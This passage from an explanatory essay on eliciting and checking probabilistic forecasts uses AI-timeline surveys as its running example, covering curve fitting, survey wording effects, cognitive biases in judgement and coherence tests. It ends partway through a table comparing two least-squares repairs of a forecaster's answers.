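Additional answers help less when they are imprecise. Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, starts with an expert whose quartiles match those of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, can have the same quartiles, but its 99% point is 21.5, compared with 2.3 for the normal. The expert then adds her 10% and 90% points, which would rule out the Cauchy if they were exact. But Gosling allows each probability to be wrong by up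 to 2.5 percentage points and each value by up to 0.05, and a Cauchy distribution fits all five answers within those margins.

### Three answers from each of 2,778 researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI uses curve fitting on a large scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 edition, which surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, 15% of those invited. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half of respondents answered fixed-probabilities questions, estimating how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half answered fixed-years questions, estimating the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided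 machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the last period was 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier edition.

Grace and colleagues removed sets of answers in which the probability fell as time passed. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each remaining set and took the mean probability across the curves for each year. The averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

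When a respondent answered "never", the researchers entered 100 million years, and they report that the exact number made no difference to the analysis. But the cumulative probability of a gamma distribution always approaches 100%, so the fitted curve cannot describe someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone is impossible. Describing that view takes both a probability that the milestone is ever reached and a curve for the date if it is.

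### Refitting the survey

Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to find out how much these choices mattered. A gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and scale, so two answers are enough to determine the curve. The curve then implies a third answer, which may differ from the one the respondent gave. For example, the median answers for the automation of all occupations were 40, 70 and 100 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points. If one respondent had given those three answers, a gamma curve through the first two would reach 90% after about 112 years instead of 100.

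Since the curve cannot match all three answers, the analyst needs a rule for trading one error against another, which statisticians call a loss function. The earlier analyses of the survey minimised the squared error, the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. Adamczewski noticed that when the gamma fitted badly, it often matched two answers closely and missed the third by a wide margin. In the examples he shows, it always matched the 50% answer and missed either the 10% or the 90% one.

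This follows from the squared-error formula. A curve that overshoots a 90% answer can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, because no probability exceeds 100%, so ignoring that answer adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. Missing a 50% answer can add up to 0.25. In one of his examples, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1. The fitted curve gave about 99.98%, or odds of roughly 7,000 to 1, so the odds were off by a factor of 777. The squared error was no larger than if the curve had given 60% for a 50% answer.

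Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which adds up

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

over the three points. This is smallest when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q approaches 100% for any p below that. We can compare the two errors by subtracting the loss that a perfect match would have. Turning 90% into 99.98% then costs about 27 times as much as turning 50% into 60%, so the fit cannot neglect the outer answer so cheaply. When he refitted the gamma curves with log loss, the extreme errors in the odds disappeared.

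A gamma curve fitted with log loss still cannot pass through three arbitrary points, and using log loss means taking extreme answers literally. Fitting 95% to an answer of 99% adds slightly more loss than fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. This is right for a respondent who has thought carefully about a 1% chance, but not for one who typed 99 to mean "almost certainly".

He also replaced the gamma with curves that interpolate between the answers and match each one exactly. The mathematical details are proprietary, and his code relies on a paid service. Other researchers can inspect his published fitted curves and try the method on a website, but they cannot check how it fills the gaps between answers or extends the tails.

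These changes barely moved the average over all respondents. Adamczewski suggests that most of the gamma fits were already acceptable, but says he does not fully understand why the effect was so small. It is probably partly because the average uses probabilities, not odds. The 777-fold error is a difference of only 10 percentage points in probability. If 15% of the curves were 10 points too high in the same year, the average would be 1.5 points too high, and errors in the other direction would reduce that further.

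His headline forecast gives a 50% chance by 2073, while the original gave 2047. The difference comes from two other changes he made, not from the new curves. He took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, and he combined the question about tasks with the one about occupations, which had produced much later dates.

Whether the effect is small also depends on how the analyst combines the curves. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, for instance, gives extreme forecasts much more weight. Adamczewski could not use this method without first trimming the data, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. The fit also matters when quoting a single respondent's 95% point, however stable the average is.

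Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues planned to use gamma curves for a similar survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), but dropped them for the same reason. They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public to forecast when AI systems would have subjective experience. For each set of three answers, they tried a metalog first, then up to three other families, and stopped at the first curve that came within one year or one percentage point of every answer. The metalog was close enough for 66.4% of respondents. No curve came close enough for 8.9%, so they left those respondents out of the analyses that needed a curve.

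Matching the answers this closely removes the distortion Adamczewski found but doesn't make the tails more trustworthy. One of the fallback families was a mixture with twelve parameters, which three answers cannot determine, so the fitting software in effect picked one of many curves that matched the answers equally well.

### Putting uncertainty on the curve itself

The fits so far treat her answers as exact and take a single curve as her distribution. Suppose instead that the probabilities for her lower and upper quartiles could each be wrong by 2.5 percentage points, as in Gosling's example. Then 3.0 years could be anywhere from her 22.5% point to her 27.5% point, and 17.6 years anywhere from her 72.5% point to her 77.5% point. The 95% point would range from 35 to 51 years on a Weibull curve and from 50 to 83 years on a lognormal. The imprecision of her answers and the choice of family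 both contribute substantially to the total range of 35 to 83 years.

Some methods allow for imprecise answers when fitting the distribution. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) treats the expert's probabilities as uncertain data, finds the parameters that best explain them, and then checks how well the fitted distribution reproduces them. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) asks for example values with a rating of how plausible each one is. It fits the height of the density to those ratings and allows each rating to be wrong by some proportion. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) calls an expert's quantiles only a preliminary guess. Its algorithm adjusts a simple starting distribution towards them but penalises complicated adjustments, so the final curve may miss some answers.

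These methods produce a single best curve. A more thorough approach treats the forecaster's density as an unknown function that the analyst has beliefs about. Before hearing any answers, he might expect the density to be smooth and roughly lognormal but be unsure of its exact height at any date. He can express these beliefs as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The heights at any set of dates jointly follow a normal distribution, and nearby dates have similar heights.

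Each answer then rules out some of the functions. The answer "A quarter of my probability lies before 2033" fixes the area under the density up to that date, and a stated mean fixes a weighted area. Areas are sums of heights, and sums of jointly normal quantities are normal, so the analyst can update the process with standard formulas. This gives him a central curve and a band around it that is narrower where the answers constrain the density more.

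In *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007) use this method with judgements about the mean and percentiles. They add judgements about the slope of the density, so an expert can say where it peaks. They can also require the density to be positive at chosen points, since a Gaussian process can otherwise take negative values.

The band depends on the analyst's starting assumptions, especially in the tail. If he assumes a thin-tailed central curve and lets the true density differ from it only by a proportion of its height, the band becomes very narrow at late dates because the central curve is close to zero there. The forecaster will then look very certain about dates he never discussed. The analyst should repeat the calculation with a heavier-tailed starting curve before relying on the band.

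### Choosing the next question

Most interviewers can get much of the benefit without a Gaussian process by comparing a few ordinary fits:

1. Fit at least one family with a light tail, one with a heavy tail, and one curve that passes through every answer.
2. Calculate the figures that somebody actually needs from each fit, and report those on which the fits agree.
3. Where they disagree, find a question that the forecaster would answer differently depending on which curve is right, and ask it.
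4. Refit with the new answer, and show her what the result implies.

The forecaster's probability of no arrival by 2050 is 21% or 22% on every curve in the table, so the analyst can report it, and another question about 2050 would not help to choose between the curves. The curves differ at the 95% point, so a useful question is "If it has not come by 2048, what is the chance that it has still not come by 2090?" The answer should be 7% if the Weibull curve is right, 20% if the metalog is right and 22% if the lognormal is right.

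She answers 15%, based on her actual curve. Her chance of no arrival by 2048 is 24.4%, so her chance of no arrival by 2090 is 0.15 × 0.244 = 3.7%. The analyst can now fit each family to her upper quartile and this new point, and use the fit only for dates after the upper quartile. The 95% point becomes 52 years on the Weibull curve and 51 on the lognormal, so this one answer reduces the gap between them from 21 years to about one. The 99% points still differ, at 96 and 109 years, because both fall after 2090.

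The precision of her answer now matters more than the choice of family. If she had said 10%, the 95% point would have been 46 and 44 years under the two families, and if she had said 20%, it would have been 59 years under both.

Showing the forecaster the fitted curve can also catch errors. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes a practice session in which a translator judged how long he would take to translate a randomly chosen page into Arabic. The analysts fitted a distribution and showed him what it implied for the fifth-quickest page of a 100-page book. He thought those times were too long, changed his judgements, and accepted the revised distribution as a reasonable picture of his beliefs. The forecaster could likewise say whether "a 5% chance that it comes after 2081" seems too high or too low.

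If she has no opinion about what happens after 2048, the analyst should give the 95% point as a range, from about 2072 to 2093 on the original fits, and say that her answers do not narrow it further.

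## How wording and habits of judgement distort the answers

The fits above assumed the forecaster's answers were correct to within a few percentage points. But psychologists have found several errors that most people make in the same direction, so these errors do not cancel out when an analyst combines several answers from one person or answers from several people.

### Giving a median or a mode instead of a mean

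A forecaster asked for her mean may instead give her mode (the most likely date) or her median (the date that seems about as likely to be too early as too late), because either is easier to name than an average of every possible date weighted by its probability.

Economists can check what people mean by a single forecast, because the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the United States asks for both a single figure for growth or inflation and a probability for each of several ranges. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, used answers from 1992 to 2004 to calculate limits on each forecaster's mean and median, without fitting curves. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that growth will be between 1% and 2%, 60% between 2% and 3%, and 20% between 3% and 4%. Her mean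 and median must both lie between 2% and 3%, so a single forecast of 3.2% cannot be either.

Most of the single forecasts fell within such limits or close to them. The rest tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the forecaster's own probabilities. The probabilities may sometimes be at fault, however. Clements (2010) found in *Explanations of the Inconsistencies in Survey Respondents' Forecasts* that some forecasters did not update their probabilities when new information arrived, and that the single forecasts were more accurate than the means of the stated distributions.

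Limits a percentage point wide cannot show whether a professional had a mean or a median in mind, but the difference has a large effect on the three-means formula. On the 2030 forecaster's curve with growing waits, the true means give a 42% chance of arrival after 2040. If she answers all three questions with medians, her waits are 7.8 years overall, 3.6 years given arrival by 2040 and 20.4 years given later arrival, and the formula gives (7.8 − 3.6)/(20.4 − 3.6) = 25%. Modes are worse because the most likely date overall is also the most likely date on its own side of the cut-off, so the formula always gives 0% or 100%.

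In *Mode, Median, and Mean as Optimal Strategies* (1964), Peterson and Miller found that people who had seen samples from a skewed distribution estimated its median and mode reasonably well, but put its mean too close to the median. This favours asking for medians. If the analyst needs a mean, he can ask for the probability of each of several periods and a typical date within each, then calculate the mean. Confusing the mean with the median does little harm within a short period, since the two are close together. Between 2040 and 2050, they are only about four months apart on her curve. The last period has no end, so it still needs a careful question about the mean.

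### Ranges that are too narrow

People usually give too narrow a range for an uncertain quantity, probably because they stay too close to their best guess. Falconer and colleagues mention studies in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% ranges contained the true value.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analyses more than 13,300 forecasts of American stock market returns, collected from financial executives over ten years. Each executive gave one figure they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below and another they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so one crash could make hundreds of them wrong.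 Even so, bad luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 44 percentage points over a decade.

If the forecaster's knowledge supports the curve with growing waits, her 80% range should run from early 2031 to mid-2064. But if she is as overconfident as the executives, the range she gives will cover only the middle 36% of that curve, from early 2034 to late 2043. A lognormal curve through those two dates reaches 95% in 2046, while the curve her knowledge supports reaches it in 2081. Choosing a different curve family cannot correct an error this large.

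Ranges found by halving are also too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked students for quartiles as well as extreme values, and the true value fell between the quartiles about a third of the time instead of half. The students improved after seeing their results, but about a fifth of the true values still fell outside their extreme values, when 2% or fewer should have.

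Changing the question seems to help more. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then how confident they were that the range contained the true value. They rescaled the ranges to a common 80% level. Across three studies with 79 experts in health and ecology, 68% of the rescaled ranges contained the true value. In the two studies that also asked for an 80% range directly, the four-step procedure did better, although the size of the advantage was uncertain. If the forecaster says "2033 to 2048" and then says she is 50% confident in that range, the analyst should record it as a 50% range.

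An analyst who has an expert's past estimates and the true values can also use them to correct the expert's new answers. Falconer and colleagues describe a method that models the expert's bias from this record, but few people have such a record for the arrival of new technologies.

### Dates named in the question

An interviewer who mentions a date may pull the answer towards it. This is called anchoring, and one explanation is that people start from the date they heard and stop adjusting too soon.

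Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995) tested how far a number in a question pulls people's estimates towards it. One group of students estimated 15 quantities, including the year the telephone was invented. Other students first said whether each true value was above or below a given number, then made their own estimate. The number was low or high compared with the first group's answers. On average, estimates from students who saw the high number exceeded those from students who saw the low number by 49% of the distance between the two numbers. If arrival dates behave the same way, asking "before or after 2035?" instead of "before or after 2055?" could make the forecaster's median about ten years earlier.

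Conditional questions about dates always supply an anchor because they have to name a cut-off. In the three-means example, the forecaster expected arrival in 2034 on average if it came by 2040, and in 2060 if it came later. If the cut-off pulls the later date to 2055, the inferred chance of arrival after 2040 rises from 42% to 11/21 = 52%. If it also pulls the earlier date to 2036, the two errors partly cancel and the result is 9/19 = 47%. The analyst cannot count on the errors cancelling, because the later date can shift much further than the earlier one.

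Telling people to ignore an anchor does little, but asking them to argue against it can help. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, brought a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and mentioned a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' valuations then differed by about 1,000 marks. When the researchers first asked why the mentioned value might be wrong, the difference shrank to about 350 marks. An interviewer can similarly ask why arrival might come long after 2040 before asking for a date. The interviewer can also ask for the forecaster's earliest and latest plausible dates before mentioning any dates, as the Sheffield protocol does.

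### Splitting an event and sharing out the probability

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Some estimated the chance of death from natural causes, giving 58% on average. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Estimates for unnatural causes rose in the same way, from 32% to 53%, so the separate estimates totalled 126%. Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that listing the parts reminds people of possibilities that the general description doesn't bring to mind.

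The forecaster gives arrival after 2050 a probability of 22%. If an interviewer asked separately about the 2050s, the 2060s and every later date, and her answers grew in the same proportion as those for natural deaths, they would add up to 27%. Requiring all her answers to total 100% does not remove the effect, because the extra probability then comes out of the periods the interviewer did not split.

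A related habit is to start with equal shares for all the categories on offer and adjust too little. In *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), people who saw a full list of reasons why a car might not start gave 7.8% to "all other problems". With half of the reasons removed from the list, that category should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. Forgetting the missing reasons could also explain this result, but Fox and Clemen (2005) concluded from five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that it could not explain the whole effect. Even leading decision analysts showed the bias, although it shrank as people knew more about the subject.

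A simple model of the habit says that the reported share for each of n categories is

reported share = (1 − w) × believed share + w/n

where w is the weight on equal shares. Let w be 0.3 for the forecaster. Suppose one interviewer offers four categories: by 2040, the 2040s, the 2050s and later. Three of them lie after 2040, and her answers put a total of 52% there. A second interviewer offers by 2033, 2033 to 2036, 2036 to 2040 and later. Now she puts only 37% after 2040, although her belief is 42% in both interviews.

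Asking both ways can help correct the answer. The two totals are 0.7 × 42% plus either three quarters or one quarter of w, so they differ by w/2. A difference of 15 points gives w = 0.3, and the analyst can then recover the 42%. This works only if the model is right and the forecaster doesn't simply make her second set of answers match the first. Halving is an easier safeguard, because she chooses the dates that make the shares equal, so equal shares are correct by design.

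### Answering as if the condition were absent

A forecaster can also accept the condition but then answer the unconditional question. Asked "If it has not come by 2040, when would you expect it?", she might give her overall mean of 2045 instead of her conditional mean of 2060. The three-means formula would then put the chance of arrival after 2040 at 100%.

In a survival chain, the same error shrinks the tail. Her correct answers for 2040, 2050 and 2060 were 0.42, 0.51 and 0.58, which multiply to 12%. If she ignores the conditions, she will answer 0.42, 0.22 and 0.12, which multiply to about 1%.

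A well-known dispute about AI concerns this error. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that ten steps would all have to succeed within two decades to produce AI cheap and capable enough to do nearly all human work. They estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
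|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGI that learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
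| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argued that some of these numbers made sense only as unconditional probabilities. If algorithms could learn nearly any human job, companies would use them to improve software and chips, so costs should fall quickly and a 16% chance of sufficiently low costs looks too small. One long critique added that the steps need not all succeed separately, because an unexpectedly good result in one area can make up for a poor one in another. It compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its mean by calculating the chance that all five exceed their own means. This gives 1/32, but the correct answer is 1/2.

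Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they knew the steps were strongly related and had allowed for this. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they told one critic that an unconditional forecast for chip production would be much lower than 46%. They also denied assuming that AI could never be much more efficient than a brain. On the second step, they replied that the algorithms might arrive late, for example in 2038, which would leave only a few years to train AI systems to do almost every job.

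The point about timing is a good one, because "algorithms by 2043" includes many futures in which the algorithms arrive shortly before the deadline. A low probability for the next step therefore does not necessarily mean that the forecasters ignored the condition. The point is less convincing as a defence of the 16%, because the third step also assumes that AGI can already learn faster than people. But critics cannot tell from the number alone whether the forecasters ignored the condition or expect less help from early AGI than the critics do.

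How to account for derailment depends on the order of the conditions. The first five steps have a joint probability of about 1%, and the last five imply a 62% chance of derailment. A critic pointed out that if the first five steps did succeed by 2043, they would probably do so only just in time, leaving little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. Sanders replied that derailments happen before transformative AGI and prevent it, rather than undoing it later. If the 1% is the chance of the first five steps in a world without derailment, multiplying by 38% is correct. If the 1% already includes worlds with wars and pandemics, multiplying by 38% counts most of the damage from those events twice. On this second reading, if any derailment makes the first five steps impossible, the answer should stay at 1% instead of falling to 0.4%. The paper's list puts derailment last, which suggests the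 second reading, while Sanders's reply fits the first.

Failing even slightly to take the conditions into account at each of ten steps would greatly change the product. If every step's chance of failure were a quarter smaller, the product would be 2.9%, about seven times as high. Reluctance to give probabilities near 100% also lowers the product, since ten steps at 95% each give only 60%.

An interviewer can ask for the probability of each step with and without its condition. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had published their unconditional figure for chips beside the 46%, readers could have seen how much difference the condition made. When the two answers are the same, the interviewer should ask why the condition makes no difference. He can also ask the forecaster, before she gives a number, to describe the world in which the condition holds, including who has the algorithms, in what year, and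 what they are doing with them. Experiments support the remedies for narrow ranges and anchoring, but this one has not been tested in that way, and a vivid description could introduce its own bias.

### Two wordings in the AI survey

Wording can greatly change the answers of people who know a field well. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, half the respondents were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half were asked when the chance would reach fixed probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The fixed-years wording had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues gave the two wordings equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

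The raw answers show the same gap before any curve fitting. According to Adamczewski, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions were 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers to the fixed-years questions were 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years. So the median chance within 20 years was 50% under the fixed-probabilities wording and 30% under the fixed-years wording. For the job of retail salesperson, the median fixed-years answer was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group said the chance would reach 50% by that date or earlier.

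A drift towards equal shares does not seem to explain this. The fixed-years questions divide the future into the first decade, the second decade, the following 20 years, and everything after that. Linear interpolation between the median fixed-probabilities answers gives each period roughly a quarter of the probability, so a drift towards equal shares would have changed almost nothing. The median fixed-years answers give the periods a much less even 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%. Anchoring on the distant dates in the fixed-years questions could have contributed, but the survey did not test this by varying those dates.

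The other large gap was between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. In the 2023 data, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or only slightly later. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they listed several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered four particular jobs and named one that might be among the last to be automated. Some may also have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would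 be possible.

The next edition of the survey had the same result. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, published that edition in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report from a Hungarian business news site, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and about 10% of those invited responded.

| Survey answers from | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
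|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is 13 years shorter, but perhaps only because both dates moved closer to the present. The expected wait for occupations was 3.9 times the wait for tasks in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Portfolio reports that the survey team still finds the size of the gap unclear and suggests that the definitions and wording account for part of it. Even the newer answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they are better evidence about the effect of wording than about what researchers expect now.

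### Is there a stable belief behind the answers?

These gaps may arise because the question distorts how a respondent reports a definite belief, or because she forms the belief only when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Winkler (1967) took a position close to the second in *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis*. He argued that people don't have a ready-made distribution in their heads. They have knowledge, and they need careful thought to express it as probabilities.

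On that view, some answers can still be mistakes. If the forecaster gave medians when the interviewer wanted means, she will correct them once she understands the difference, without changing her mind about the technology. She will do the same if she overlooked a condition and it is pointed out. But suppose she gives a 30% chance of arrival within 20 years, then later names 20 years as her 50% date. If she sees the conflict and still has no reason to prefer either answer, she may not have a more precise belief for the interviewer to find.

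We cannot tell from the AI survey which of these describes its respondents. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody had to reconcile conflicting answers. Because the wordings were assigned at random, we can infer that many respondents would have answered differently under the other wording, but not what they would have said after comparing the two. A better test would be to ask the same people both ways, some weeks apart, then show them both answers and let them revise. If people who started with different wordings ended up with similar dates, that would be evidence that they had a belief they could recover by reflecting. If they each stayed near their first answer, that would suggest that the first question had shaped their belief.

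The fixed-years effect has had the same direction in all three editions from 2016 to 2023, but that is not enough to correct for it. Comparing the two wordings shows how far apart the answers are, not how far either set is from the respondents' considered view. Averaging the two sets of answers corrects the effect only if their errors are about equal and opposite, and nobody has shown that they are. Adamczewski's combination of the answers on tasks and occupations has the same problem.

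A forecaster's answers probably depend less on wording when she knows the subject well, since Fox and Clemen found that knowledge reduces the tendency to assign equal probabilities to the listed outcomes. An interviewer can test how much wording matters by asking one important question in two ways. If the answers still differ, say 30% and 50%, after the forecaster has compared them, the analyst should run the calculation with each and check whether the decision changes.

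## Checking the answers against each other and repairing them

If the forecaster gives an event a 30% chance under one wording and 50% under another, the conflict is obvious. Most contradictions are harder to spot because they involve three or four answers, each of which looks reasonable by itself. To find them, the analyst checks whether the answers are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

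### Five tests

The table lists five tests in the order an analyst would run them. The first three use only answers about dates, and the last two also need answers about a scenario, in this case heavy public funding.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probabilities never fall | 58% by 2040, 79% by 2050 | 58% by 2040, 50% by 2050 |
| The overall mean lies between the means on either side of a cut-off | 2034 if by 2040, 2060 if later, 2045 overall | 2034 if by 2040, 2060 if later, 2062 overall |
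| The expected date, t + m(t), never moves earlier as t rises | 2060 if not by 2040, 2075 if not by 2050 | 2060 if not by 2040, 2058 if not by 2050 |
| Scenario answers average to the unconditional answer | Arrival 80% with funding and 40% without, even odds of funding, 60% overall | The same, but 70% overall |
| P(A and B) is the same by either route | Funding 50%, arrival given funding 80%; arrival 60%, funding given arrival 67% | The same, but funding given arrival 50% |

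Before checking the answers against each other, the analyst should make sure they all treat the possibility that the event never happens in the same way. Otherwise he may combine probabilities that allow for that possibility with mean dates that assume the event happens, and wrongly conclude that the forecaster has contradicted herself.

In the failing example for the second test, the three-means formula gives a 28/26, or 108%, chance of arrival after 2040. Each conditional mean must also lie on its own side of the cut-off, so "2038" is not a valid answer to a question that begins "if it has not come by 2040".

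The third test works because another decade without arrival rules out only the earliest remaining dates, so the average of the dates left cannot become earlier. A forecaster who fails it may have pictured a version of 2050 in which the work is nearly finished. The interviewer can ask her to drop that extra assumption.

In the fourth test, an overall answer of 70% would be correct if the chance of heavy funding were 75% instead of 50%, so the mistake could be in the 50%. An overall answer of 85% would be worse because it is higher than her answers in both scenarios, so no chance of heavy funding could produce it. The test applies to probabilities and means but not to medians, because the overall median is not generally a weighted average of the medians in each scenario.

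For the last test, let A be arrival by 2040 and B be heavy funding. P(A and B) can be calculated as P(B) × P(A given B), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. It can also be calculated as P(A) × P(B given A), which is 0.6 × 0.67 = 40% in the passing example but 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% in the failing one. In the failing example, she left the chance of heavy funding at 50% given arrival by 2040, although such an arrival would be evidence that funding was heavy.

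### Testing all the answers at once

A set of answers can pass a short list of consistency tests and still be contradictory. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, describe a general check. They treat the probability of every possible combination of circumstances as an unknown and write each answer as an equation or inequality in those unknowns. The answers are inconsistent if no values satisfy them all. If exactly one set of values does, the answers determine the whole distribution.

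For arrival dates, the unknowns are the probabilities of each year. They cannot be negative and must add up to 1. "If it has not come by 2040, there is a 49% chance that it comes by 2050" becomes

P(2040 to 2050) − 0.49 × P(after 2040) = 0

A conditional mean works the same way. If her mean arrival year, given arrival after 2040, is 2060, then the sum of (year − 2060) × P(year) over all years after 2040 must be zero. These conditions are all linear, so a computer can use linear programming to look for probabilities that satisfy them. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a single linear program checks everything the rules of probability imply for a set of answers.

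The same calculation can measure how bad a contradiction is. Bruno de Finetti showed that someone's probabilities are incoherent exactly when another person could combine bets at those odds to make a guaranteed profit, known as a Dutch book. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), a language model put the chance of a small fall in a share price at 0.4000, a small rise at 0.3833, and either one at 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bet a third of a unit on each of the separate events, and a third of a unit against the combined one, would gain 0.011 whatever happened. The same figure is the size of the smallest correction. The three answers become coherent if each moves by 0.011, and no smaller limit on the changes would be enough. An analyst can therefore report 0.011 as the distance from coherence without mentioning bets.

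### Why a check needs a spare question

If the forecaster had given only her three mean dates, the three-means formula would return a probability between 0 and 1 as long as the dates were in the right order, and the analyst could not tell whether she believed it. Her three survival-chain answers are an even weaker check, since any three numbers between 0 and 1 produce a valid curve. To test her more closely, the interviewer has to ask for a quantity that her other answers already imply, such as the chance of no arrival by 2060, and compare her answer with the implied value.

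One or two such questions may be enough. In *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, Olson and Karvetski (2013) wanted only one probability from each set of related questions and asked two more only to measure coherence. But a perfect score on a few questions is weak evidence of coherence. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding questions can increase their measure of incoherence but never reduce it, so an analyst comparing two people needs to ask both the same questions.

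The spare answer must also be a fresh judgement. If the forecaster has just said 0.42, 0.51 and 0.58, she can multiply them and report 12% without thinking about 2060. The interviewer should therefore ask the spare question before the chain or long after it, and preferably in a different form.

### Repair by asking again

The 2030 forecaster says that the chance of arrival after 2040 is 0.42, and that she expects arrival in 2034 on average if it comes by then and in 2060 if it comes later. This time she gives 2048 for her overall mean. It lies between the other two dates, so it passes the second test, but her other answers imply

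0.58 × 2034 + 0.42 × 2060 = 2044.9

The gap is 3.1 years. If she rounded her dates to the nearest year and her probability to the nearest percentage point, rounding could account for at most 1.1 years of it.

The interviewer should first show her the conflict and work out what each answer would have to be if the other three were correct:

| Answer | She said | Needed if the others are right |
|---|---|---|
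| Overall mean | 2048 | 2045 |
| Chance of arrival after 2040 | 42% | 54% |
| Mean if by 2040 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Mean if later | 2060 | 2067 |

She can probably reject 2039 immediately, because it would mean almost every early arrival came just before the cut-off. To choose among the others, the interviewer can ask how she reached her answers. If she says 2048 was a rough feeling and the 42% came from considering particular research projects, replacing 2048 with 2045 is the natural correction. If she remembers that she left out the chance of a long funding drought, the 42% or the 2060 should change instead. These corrections don't need a formula, and they use knowledge the analyst doesn't have.

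### Repair by weighted least squares

Sometimes the forecaster is no longer available, or sees the conflict and has no idea which answer to change. The analyst can then change all four answers by as little as possible, letting the less reliable ones move further. Let μ be the overall mean wait from 2030, p the chance of arrival after 2040, and a and b the early and late mean waits. He chooses the values that minimise

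(μ − 18)²/s₁² + (p − 0.42)²/s₂² + (a − 4)²/s₃² + (b − 30)²/s₄²

subject to μ = (1 − p)a + pb. Each s is the typical error he expects in that answer, so an answer with a small s is expensive to move.

Suppose he expects errors of 3 years in the overall mean, 5 percentage points in the probability, 1 year in the early mean and 3 years in the late mean. To see which answer will change most in the repair, he multiplies each error by its effect on the gap. An error of 3 years in the overall mean changes the gap by 3 years. An error of 0.05 in the probability changes it by 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 years, and the errors in the early and late means change it by 0.6 and 1.3 years. Each answer's adjustment closes a share of the gap roughly proportional to the square of its number, so adjusting the overall mean closes about 70% of the gap.

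The table compares this repair with one by an analyst who trusts the overall mean to within 1 year but expects an error of 10 percentage points in the probability.

| Answer | She said | Overall mean less reliable | Probability less reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
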